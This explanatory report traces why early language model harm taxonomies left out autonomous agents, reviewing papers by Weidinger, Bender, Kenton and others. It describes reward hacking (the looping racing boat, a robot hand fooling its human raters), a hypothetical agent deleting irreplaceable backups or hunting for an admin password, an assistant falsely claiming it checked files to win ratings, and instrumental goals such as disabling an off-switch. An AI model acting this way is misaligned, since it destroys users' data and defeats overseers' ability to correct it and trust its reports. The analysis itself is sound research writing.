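# The Absence of Autonomous Agency from Early Language Model Harm Taxonomies

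## Language models, agents and the classification of harm

A harm taxonomy classifies the ways a technology can hurt people. Researchers published the first broad taxonomies for language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in 2021 and 2022. These covered discriminatory text, leaks of personal data, false information, fraud and other harms. Most entries described harms that occur when a person reads, believes or misuses text that a model has produced. The taxonomies had no category for a system that pursues a goal and carries out the actions itself.

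Developers now routinely connect a language model to a web browser, a company database or a programmer's tools and let it work through a task with little supervision. They call the result an AI agent. Early lists of language model harms left out autonomous agency, partly on purpose. To see why this looked reasonable at the time, it helps to know what a language model does and how little it takes to turn one into an agent.

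### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the standard construction, which breaks the probability of a whole sequence *w* of *T* words into a product of smaller ones:

$$p(w) = p(w_1) \cdot p(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p(w_T \mid w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

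The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. In an example with invented numbers, if the model gives "the" a 5 percent chance of opening a text, "boat" a 0.2 percent chance after "the", and "sank" a 3 percent chance after "the boat", then "the boat sank" has probability 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.03, or three in a million.

Developers train the model on batches of text, much of it from the web. For each batch, a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine these probabilities) so that the sequences in the batch become more likely.

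Weidinger and colleagues point out that the model outputs only a probability for each possible next word. To generate text, separate software picks a word from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most probable word tends to work badly, so developers add a little randomness to the choice among likely words. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and it has no effect outside the text until someone or something uses the output.

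### From text to action

A language model produces only text, but it can act if another program executes the commands it writes. Developers call the software around the model a scaffold. They describe in the model's input which tools it can use and the exact format for requesting one. When the model generates a request in that format, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes tool calling as the step that turns language into executable actions.

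The model might generate a request for the list of files in a folder. The scaffold fetches the list and adds it to the model's input, and the model may then generate a request to open one of the files. For longer tasks, the scaffold can keep notes from earlier steps in a memory store and retrieve them when needed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress and then acts on its environment with the tools it has. Because of the loop, one instruction from a person can lead to dozens of actions that nobody has reviewed. The model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window.

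*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or delegating tasks to other agents. This definition is typical of current usage.

The older papers use similar terms with different meanings. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) reserved "language agent" for a system whose only action is to output natural language text, which excludes a model that can delete files.

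*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on four characteristics, including how directly a system affects the world without a human in between. It distinguishes agency from autonomy, the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots have a great deal of autonomy but little or no agency, since they do a fixed job inside the factory. Neither word, in this usage, implies that a machine is conscious or morally responsible.

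### One storage bill, two arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a firm's monthly cloud storage bill has grown, and an employee asks a language model to cut it. The largest item on the bill is a set of backups that nobody has opened for a year. They hold the only surviving copy of the firm's older customer records, because someone deleted those records from the live database to make it faster. The employee's request does not mention the backups.

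In version A, the model is a chat assistant. It replies with a list of suggestions and the commands to carry them out, including one that deletes the backups. An administrator copies the commands into the storage system and runs them.

In version B, the firm has given the model credentials for the firm's storage account and a scaffold that executes any command the model generates. The model requests a list of the account's contents, receives the names and sizes, and issues the command to delete the backups, all before the firm finds out.

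The instruction and the mistake are the same in both versions, and the delete command could be identical. But in version A the administrator takes the last step before the harm, and she could have asked what was in the folder. In version B the system takes that step. The last relevant thing any person did was to hand over the credentials and type the request, when nobody knew that a deletion was coming.

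Version A also carries risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a "human in the loop" as an arrangement in which people review and approve actions before a system executes them. The administrator provides that protection only if she reads and understands the commands, and after running fifty harmless suggestions from the same assistant, she may not read the next one. In version B, Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility onto it, so the people who built it and the firm that gave it the credentials are still responsible for the loss.

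### Harm, hazard and risk

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies safety engineering's distinction between hazard, harm and risk to language models, using household examples. A hazard is a potential source of a bad outcome, such as a bottle of bleach or a swimming pool. Harm is the bad outcome itself, such as a bleach burn or a drowning. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be.

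In the storage case, the hazard is a command that would delete the only copy of the customer records, and the harm is the loss of those records. The hazard exists as soon as the model generates the command. The harm is equally severe in both versions, so the risk differs only if the probability that the command takes effect differs. That probability is presumably higher when the system executes its own commands, but how much higher depends on how closely the administrator in version A checks them.

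Usage varies somewhat, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which presents definitions the intergovernmental organisation developed with a group of experts, applies "hazard" to events. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, such as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could have led to such harm. On these definitions the deletion is an incident in both versions, because "directly or indirectly" covers the administrator's keystrokes. If she had noticed the command and refused to run it, the event would presumably be a hazard.

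A taxonomy organises such harms, or the risks of them, into a usable form. Weidinger and colleagues intended theirs to support responsible decisions in organisations that work on language models, inform public discussion, and guide research on preventing the harms. They also wanted it to help researchers act on problems that had not yet occurred. Safety test designers can write test questions for each entry in a taxonomy, so a harm without an entry is easier to overlook.

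A taxonomy has limits even for the harms it includes. Derczynski and colleagues call taxonomies invaluable for mapping the field but too broad for judging a particular product. Their example is false information, which may pose a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low one when someone is writing a story.

### Misalignment and the boat race

The early taxonomies sorted harms mostly by what happens to people, while another body of research starts from faults in the machine's behaviour. A system is misaligned when its behaviour or goals depart from what its designers or users intended. One common cause is misspecification, which Kenton and colleagues define broadly as a designer's mistake in implementing the task, including badly chosen training data, a badly designed training process or a badly written objective. The request in the storage case had the same defect. It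 was worded "cut the bill" but meant "cut the bill without losing anything we need", and the omission led to the damage. Safety engineers already treat misspecification as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, lists goal misspecification as a well-established one.

The best-known illustration comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI article by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a program to play it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. Most human players understand that the point of the game is to finish the race, preferably first, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. Clark and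 Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and used it as the reward.

The trained program found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Without needing to finish, the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

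In a simplified version of the game, the course holds *N* targets worth *r* points each and nothing else earns points. A boat that races to the finish collects at most *Nr*. A boat that circles among three reappearing targets collects 3*r* per lap, so it draws level after *N*/3 laps and keeps gaining for as long as the game runs. Circling was therefore the better strategy by the measure the program received.

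Researchers at Google DeepMind (2020) made the point more generally. Points for targets are a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn than it would be with a single reward at the end. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the designer gives every position a value and rewards only the difference when the boat moves from one position to another. A full circle then earns nothing overall because the boat ends where it began, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

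This kind of behaviour is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The boat's program only maximised the number it received, although the word "hacking" suggests cunning. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such surprises from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a designer has to judge a reward together with the whole environment. The boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. *AI Finds A Way* also connects the case to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and reports that such failures persist in systems built on newer models trained on internet-scale data.

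The boat-racing case is hard to fit into a fixed scheme. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and records its timing as post-deployment, although the boat raced only in an OpenAI experiment.

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Such goals are a different source of trouble, because they can arise even when the designer has stated the objective correctly. Money and access are the standard examples, since they are useful for almost anything. Kenton and colleagues mention two that worry researchers more: tampering with the channel through which people give the system feedback, and disabling an off-switch. A system cannot complete any task once someone has switched it off, so its objective may favour disabling the off-switch even if it does not mention one.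 If the model in version B had lacked permission to delete the backups and had looked for an administrator's password, getting the password would have been an instrumental goal.

### Two research communities

Most of the researchers who wrote about harm from AI before 2021 belonged to one of two groups, which asked different questions.

The first is known as FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and its main conference is FAccT. Its members study whom algorithms harm once organisations use them, how the harm happens, and who should answer for it. Chan and colleagues credit this research with documenting harm in health care, finance, policing and recommendation systems, much of it to groups that were already disadvantaged. A typical study they cite, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial products that classify faces in photographs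 as male or female, and broke down the errors by skin type as well as gender. The products failed most often on darker-skinned women, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

The software in that study only labels photographs. FATE researchers also examined automated decision-making, in which an algorithm makes a decision about a person without human intervention, for example in the courts or in public services. They were therefore familiar with the idea of machines acting without human involvement, but they had seldom encountered a machine in actual use that receives a goal and works out its own way of reaching it.

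The second community studies AI alignment. Its central question, as Kenton and colleagues put it, is how to create an agent that behaves as a human wants. In a typical 2017 study, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried one of the remedies that Clark and Amodei had suggested for the boat, which was to have people judge the behaviour instead of writing down a reward. The program began by acting at random. From time to time a person watched two short video clips of it and picked the one closer to the goal, and the researchers trained the program on a reward inferred from those choices.

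This worked for a number of tasks, but a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on the screen to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues relate that the person saw the scene from only one angle and could not tell the difference. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Human approval, which had replaced the game score, was also a proxy that a program could satisfy without doing the task.

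The two groups focus on different sources of harm. One worries that a face classifier may do exactly what its buyer wants and still harm the people in front of the camera, whereas alignment researchers worry first about a system that does something its makers did not want. The two concerns are hard to separate fully, because someone has to decide whose wishes count. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system should be aligned with an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity. They also observe that alignment research had so far mostly imagined a machine that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world, such as a cleaning robot, and had paid comparatively little attention to systems that only produce language.

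## Two papers of March 2021: one on harms, one on alignment

Alignment researchers had a reason for paying so little attention to language. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its reward depends on an office free of messes, it might disable its vision. While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. The remaining problem concerned checks that are impractical to make often. The robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it can't keep asking everyone whether they have lost something.

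Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to grow as systems became more autonomous. They wrote that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while machines that control industrial processes can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. In the storage case, the same difference exists between an assistant that suggests a delete command and a system that runs it.

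The claim was modest. It compared two kinds of system, and the speech systems that some of the group had worked on were speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text. They also mentioned in passing that a language model could output offensive text with great confidence, but the next sentence moved on to an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity. Privacy, fairness and abuse appeared near the end, in a list of related problems that other researchers were studying.

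The remedies also assumed a machine that moves things around. To discourage side effects such as the broken vase, a designer could subtract from the robot's reward a penalty proportional to *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. Amodei and colleagues noted that the robot would then resist every change, including those other people make. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had stood still, but that is hard to define for a room and harder for a conversation. Five years later, Kenton and colleagues considered a related approach, penalizing a system for reducing its ability to perform future tasks, but could not see how to measure that reduction when the system's environment is a person it talks to.

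### Harm in conversation

Researchers who studied harmful language started with the words themselves. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) adapted Amodei and colleagues' idea of an accident to chatbots. They called a behaviour safe if it has no offensive or harmful effect on the people in the conversation. Their examples included a medical chatbot that gives bad advice and a car's voice assistant that tells a driver to take a sharp left at speed.

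In one experiment on privacy, they added ten pairs of "secret" phrases to 10,000 pairs of lines from technical support chats and trained a simple dialogue model on the mixture. When they entered the first phrase of each secret pair, the model produced the second with nearly 100 percent accuracy, unless the secrets were made of ordinary lines from the chats.

Henderson and colleagues did discuss objectives. A designer can fairly easily write an objective for a chatbot with a definite task, such as finishing the task in as few turns as possible, but not for one meant to hold a general conversation. They warned that a badly specified reward could be catastrophic in a system that learns while it talks to users. They had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it posted racial slurs. Even in that case, the chatbot harmed people through what it wrote.

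### The stochastic parrot

At the FAccT conference in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big. The models they compared ranged from DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion.

Some of the harms they described arise before a model produces any text. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people most exposed to climate damage, such as residents of the Maldives, are also among the least likely to have a large model in their own language.

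Bender and colleagues begin their account of bias with who writes the internet. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, an earlier model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow the sample further. Another dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which also removed some of what LGBTQ people had written for one another. They concluded that a bigger dataset is not necessarily more diverse. It also becomes too large to document, and it preserves older attitudes after social movements have changed how people talk.

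The table gives the main harms they listed. The last column, added for this report, shows who acts between the model's output and the harm.

| Harm | Mechanism | Who acts in between |
|---|---|---|
| Climate damage, and research that only rich institutions can afford | Larger models need more energy and money to train | Nobody; the harm comes before any output |
| Distress from slurs and stereotypes | The model reproduces, and may amplify, associations in its data | A reader |
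| Discrimination | Generated text teaches or reinforces stereotypes | A reader who then treats someone else worse |
| Unfair classification or search results | Another system uses the model as a component and inherits its bias | Sometimes nobody the affected person can see |
| Extremist recruitment | Someone generates plausible text in bulk | The recruiter and the recruit |
| Wrongful arrest | A fluent translation hides an error | The police |
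| Exposure of personal data | Large models memorise parts of their training text | Someone who extracts it |

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the Arabic for "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The post was a short phrase, so the case is weak evidence about large models in particular. Bender and colleagues used it to argue that fluent software could hide such errors better in longer passages.

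Biased classifiers come closest to causing harm on their own, because their output can determine what happens to someone without a person reviewing it. But a classifier only sorts the inputs it receives. In the other cases where a model's text causes harm, a person reads the text, spreads it or acts on it.

The paper's title comes from its account of why people take generated text seriously. Bender and colleagues argue that when we understand a sentence, we automatically build a partial model of what its author believes, is trying to convey, and assumes we already know, even when we don't know who the author is. A language model's training data contains only the form of language, the sequences of words, and never includes sharing a thought with a listener. Its text therefore has no communicative intent, and any meaning comes from the reader. The paper calls a language model a stochastic parrot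 because it stitches together linguistic forms according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues address the objection that a model might seem to have intent because developers can steer it towards a chosen topic or style. They reply that one should ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of its output. They return to accountability when they sum up the risks, noting that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it.

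On this account, a category for harms that come from what the system is trying to do would be empty, because the system isn't trying to do anything. The group kept that emphasis in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks, cited their paper in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru had founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four also criticised the letter for turning attention to imagined "powerful digital minds". A separate dispute later arose over whether talk of agency hides the people responsible.

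Even if a model means nothing by its text, the text can have effects when a program executes it. In the storage case, the command deletes the backups either way. A model without communicative intent can also score well on a badly written objective, as the boat did. Bender and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They said they were concentrating on models that generate text, and they had human readers in mind.

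### Delegate agents and language agents

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind published *Alignment of Language Agents* the same month. The paper contrasted language agents, which are text-only, with delegate agents, its term for the machines acting on a person's behalf that alignment researchers had usually imagined. Kenton and colleagues suspected that researchers had neglected language agents because they thought such systems could not do serious harm. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for that view and set out to challenge it. Laura Weidinger, one of the paper's authors, went on to lead the December 2021 taxonomy, which reused the paper's definition of a language agent.

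Alignment research had one precedent. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues analysed an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical machine of at least human intelligence that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that it would be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Kenton and colleagues dropped the assumption about intelligence so that they could discuss existing models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

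"Alignment of Language Agents" also argues that language agents are a good place to start work on alignment. Language models were improving quickly, and companies can deploy software faster than robots. A system that can only write is arguably safer because it has less opportunity to take control of its surroundings. It might also be able to explain itself in words, although the paper cautions that it would need an incentive to give true explanations.

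Kenton and colleagues start with the designer's mistakes, which they sort by where they occur. The training data may be unsuitable, since web text contains prejudice and errors that nobody wants a language model to reproduce. Filtering helps only partly. They also expected that models would soon train on text generated by other models and become more confident in their own output.

The training process can also be wrong even if the data and the reward are right. Their example concerns two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and both revise it after each step towards a target:

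$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available next, while SARSA uses the action actually taken next.

In an invented example with no discounting, a cleaning robot can enter room A, where finishing the job earns 10 points, or room B, where it earns 6. In room A, a person stops the robot half the time, and it earns nothing. Q-learning values entering room A at 10, because finishing is the best thing to do there, and the robot keeps going in. SARSA values it at about 5, the average of what happened, so the robot ends up choosing room B and avoiding interruption. A designer who picked SARSA but wanted the robot to ignore the possibility of interruption has misspecified the task, even though every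 reward is correct.

The remaining kind of mistake occurs in situations unlike those in training. When a tester asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered "the ideas of a sleep furiously", as if the question made sense. Someone else showed that GPT-3 answered better when its input included examples of how to handle nonsense, but it still gave nonsense replies to many nonsense questions.

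### Deception without intent

Kenton and colleagues write that these mistakes can lead to four kinds of behaviour: deception, manipulation, harmful content and objective gaming. They adapt their definition of deception from the study of animal signals. An agent deceives a person when the person responds to a signal, or to the withholding of one, in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true, when X is false. The benefit to the agent is a higher score on its objective, or on an objective that researchers infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

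Suppose developers train a chat assistant to get high ratings from its users. It tells the employee with the storage bill that it has checked the backups and found only duplicates, though it never checked them, and she gives it top marks. Her reaction would be reasonable if the check had taken place, and it raises the assistant's score, so the false statement counts as deception. If the assistant gained nothing from it, the same statement would only be an error. Kenton and colleagues left intention out of the definition because they doubted that anyone could establish what a system intends. The definition is therefore compatible with the view that a language model means nothing by its words.

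Manipulation has a similar structure. The person's response benefits the agent and comes about because the agent bypassed her rational deliberation, induced a faulty mental state, or put her under pressure. Examples include flattery, guilt, and a threat to stop talking to her. Kenton and colleagues admit that this definition is too broad, since it covers a film's plot twist, but they preferred to catch too much rather than too little. They worried most that an agent might manipulate the people who give it feedback into rating it more highly, or persuade a human gatekeeper to let it use the internet or control physical equipment.

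The evidence for all this was thin in 2021. The best example came from a 2017 experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues, in which software trained to negotiate by practising against copies of itself learned to deceive, although nobody had designed it to. The same system also gamed its objective. Its reward covered success in negotiation but not the use of comprehensible language, and it developed a jargon that worked well against earlier versions of itself but that people could not understand. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write summaries that a second model, fitted to human judgments, would rate highly. Eventually the summaries got high ratings from the second model but poor ones from people. Kenton and colleagues had no example of manipulation by a language agent and relied on thought experiments from earlier alignment work.

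Harmful content was the best documented of the four. When a group of doctors tried out GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, a message asked whether the writer should commit suicide, and the model replied "I think you should". Bender and colleagues would trace such an answer to uncurated data and to a reader who takes it for advice. But Kenton and colleagues trace it to a designer who trained the model on the wrong data for the job, which implies that a better specification could have prevented it.

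### What each paper left to others

Kenton and colleagues set aside several issues that they called important and complementary to their own: malicious use, accidental misuse by people who misunderstand the output, the concentration of benefits in wealthy countries, poorer performance for speakers of some languages and dialects, disputes over whose idea of good language a model should follow, undue trust, and job losses. Most of these would suit a FATE conference. For the concentration of benefits, they cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they described as being about the dangers that come with the size of models and datasets.

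Bender and colleagues listed many harms without relying on the concept of goals. Kenton and colleagues had a theory of how a system comes to pursue the wrong objective, but they applied it only to systems that write. Neither paper covers version B of the storage case. Kenton and colleagues came closer, since the condition missing from the request is a plain case of misspecification, but a deletion is not natural language text.

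They acknowledged that the distinction between delegate and language agents "can be fuzzy", because someone could connect a language agent's outputs to physical actuators, such as motors and switches. They kept the distinction because they believed that text-only systems had risks of their own, and deception and manipulation are good reasons to think so.

Kenton and colleagues had worried that a model might persuade a gatekeeper to give it internet access. Later systems gained the ability to act by an easier route. Developers provided the access themselves because customers wanted it, and a scaffold could run a model's commands without robotic hardware. The argument that a text-only system is easier to control no longer applied to these systems, but the analysis of misspecification still did, since none of its three kinds of mistake depends on the output being prose.

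The vocabulary also changed. By 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, were using "language agent" for a system that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue goals autonomously. That is close to what Kenton and colleagues had called a delegate agent. The two philosophers found the design reassuring, partly because it stores the system's goals as text that people can read.

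Surveys of language model safety continued to treat agents as a special case. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) divided the field into data, model, prompts, alignment and scale, and made "agentic alignment" one of five subcategories of alignment.

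## The language model risk taxonomies of 2021 and 2022

DeepMind researchers began their own list of language model risks in autumn 2020, a few months before Kenton and colleagues published their alignment paper. They finished the list in summer 2021, and Weidinger and 22 colleagues, all affiliated with DeepMind, released it that December. They drew candidate risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, from civil society groups and news reports, and from their own experience.

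The same 23 people presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at the FAccT conference in June 2022. To develop the taxonomy, they held "horizon-scanning" workshops, in which DeepMind researchers tried to identify risks that had not yet appeared, and then read widely to look for gaps. They called it comprehensive but expected to add risks over time. Researchers at MIT later based a general catalogue of AI risks on the 2022 version, so its categories came to be applied well beyond language models.

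### Twenty-one risks in six areas

The areas group risks by how they arise. Discrimination arises because a model faithfully reproduces its training text, including the prejudice in it. Information hazards, which are harms from true information, arise when a model leaks or infers private data. Misinformation arises because a model rates sentences by how likely they are, and a likely sentence can be false. Malicious uses arise when people deliberately use a model to cause harm. Human-computer interaction harms arise when people conversing with a system trust it too much or treat it as a person. The last area covers the effects of widespread use on jobs, energy and inequality.

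| Area | Risk | Label in 2021 | Last step before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | The text itself |
| | Exclusionary norms, such as a definition of "family" that leaves out single parents | Observed | The text itself |
| | Toxic language | Observed | The text itself |
| | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Observed | Developer |
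| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | The text itself |
| | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Malicious user |
| | Leaking or inferring other sensitive information, such as a security flaw | Anticipated | Malicious user |
| Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information | Observed | Trusting user |
| | Material harm from false or poor information, for example in medicine or law | Observed | Trusting user |
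| | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | Trusting user |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Malicious user |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Malicious user |
| | Code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use | Anticipated | Malicious user |
| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Malicious user |
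| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance or unsafe use by people who see the system as human-like | Anticipated | Trusting user |
| | Exploiting trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated | Trusting user |
| | Stereotypes implied by the system's apparent gender or ethnicity | Observed | The text itself |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of running models | Observed | Developer |
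| | Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Employer |
| | Damage to creative economies | Anticipated | Developer or employer |
| | Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Developer |

### Who takes the last step

The last column is this report's own interpretation. It shows whose action finally causes the harm once a model has produced its output. "The text itself" means that no further action is needed, because reading or disclosing the output is already harmful. A trusting user believes or relies on the output, and a malicious user intends the harm. "Developer" and "employer" stand for the organisations that build, run or adopt a system.

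Weidinger and colleagues illustrated every risk outside the last area with an invented question and answer, which settles the matter in most rows. For fraud, a user asks for a personalised email exchange that poses as a relative to get someone's bank details, and the model complies. For inferred private information, the user asks about a politician's personal life, intending to blackmail or stalk him.

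On this reading, a malicious user takes the last step in six of the 21 risks, a trusting user in five, and a developer or employer in five. In the remaining five, the text itself is the last step. The system never takes the last step except by producing text.

Some of the assignments are debatable. An employer could also misuse an inference about somebody's health. When a user tells a chatbot too much, the disclosure may not hurt anyone until a company exploits it, which would move that row to the developer. Someone who asks an honest question and gets a true but dangerous answer is not malicious, and Weidinger and colleagues discuss such people under sensitive information. Moving these rows changes the totals but doesn't create a row for a system that acts.

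Of the harms in these taxonomies, stereotyping comes closest to requiring an autonomous agent. Stereotypes can cause allocational harm, an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, when someone uses a language model in software that makes decisions about people. A company could let such software reject job applicants with no recruiter involved, but Weidinger and colleagues describe a tool that recommends candidates to recruiters, so a person is still involved. Either way, the software is a sorting tool of the kind that Bender and colleagues had already discussed.

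### Observed and anticipated

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues labeled 11 risks "observed" and 10 "anticipated". They later defined an anticipated risk as one nobody had yet seen in language models but likely enough to merit attention. The 2022 version still gives the total as 21 risks, although it has only 20 headings, ten of each kind. They had merged some entries and made manipulation a separate one.

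The line between observed and anticipated risks was not entirely firm. In 2021 disinformation counted as anticipated, even though a college student had already used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. In 2022 disinformation became an observed risk, while unequal access moved from observed to anticipated.

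Weidinger and colleagues classed the environmental harm of running models as "observed" in both versions, but most of their measurements concerned training, which they had put out of scope. They gave about 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training DeepMind's model Gopher and 552 for GPT-3. For running models, they relied on statements by Amazon and Nvidia that 80 to 90 percent of machine learning demand comes from use. From this they inferred, reasonably but indirectly, that running a model may use more energy than training it.

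The evidence that models lead users to unethical or illegal actions, classed as an observed risk in 2021, was also thin. In the cited test, models had to match virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour, and GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance. This result makes bad advice plausible but doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

The taxonomy included risks without requiring much proof. In 2022, it gave observed risks sections on evidence and mitigation, but described anticipated risks in less detail, with little more than a paragraph needed for each. It could therefore have included a category for systems that act, even without a documented case.

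### Near misses

The entry on unethical and illegal actions describes harm that no person intended at the outset. In its invented example, a user who keeps fighting with his wife asks for advice, and the model cites a fabricated study in which "physical escalation" helped 65 percent of couples. Weidinger and colleagues call the risk especially pernicious when the user had no wish to cause harm. The idea of violence comes from the generated text, so the case is closer to harm by a machine than fraud or disinformation, where a person supplies the purpose, but the violence still happens only if the husband acts on the advice.

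In 2022 the researchers merged this risk into the broader entry on material harm. Their evidence for that entry included several models that could not reliably distinguish ethical from unethical actions. They worried about the advice such a model might give. The same weakness would matter in a model that chose its own actions, but they did not mention that possibility.

In their entry on malicious code, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that code from language models still needed human intervention and curation to run smoothly, but that future tools might write simple working programs "increasingly autonomously". Here "autonomously" describes how the program is written. In the entry's example, a user asks for a virus to attack the computers of the Panama Canal Authority and receives working or nearly working code, which somebody must then launch. The entry also mentions code that could help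 to build autonomous weapons, but there the machine that acts on its own is something a malicious person makes with a language model's help.

The 2022 version of this entry is shorter and no longer includes the sentence about autonomy. It keeps a warning from the developers of Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, that such tools might make it cheaper to write malware that changes its own features to escape detection. Under privacy leaks, the 2022 paper adds that Copilot had disclosed working API keys, the codes that let one program use another company's service. In version B of the storage case, a credential of this kind allows the system to delete the backups. Weidinger and colleagues treated the keys as secrets that a model might reveal and did not consider what a model might do with them.

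Of the listed harms, manipulation comes closest to autonomous agency because it involves an objective, but the 2021 entry was mostly about privacy. For example, a user asks what to cook, and the system answers that it depends on her mood and asks how she is feeling. She might then reveal more than she would to a person, since she doesn't fear a machine's judgement. In one study, people told a chatbot with a human-like manner more about themselves than they told a machine-like one.

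The entry also cites a 2017 negotiation experiment in which software learned to deceive while pursuing its goals. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues gave manipulation its own heading and wrote that a conversational agent might learn to exploit people's cognitive biases, for instance by deceiving someone "in order to achieve an overarching objective". The manipulation entry, which draws most on reinforcement learning, is the only one in either version where a system harms someone in pursuit of its own objective.

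Planning also appears in the 2021 version, under fraud. The negotiation software used a technique called dialogue rollouts, simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message to choose what to send. Weidinger and colleagues warned that scammers could use the technique to get private information or manipulate a victim. Chan and colleagues later counted planning as one mark of agency, but Weidinger and colleagues treated it here as a feature of a scammer's tool.

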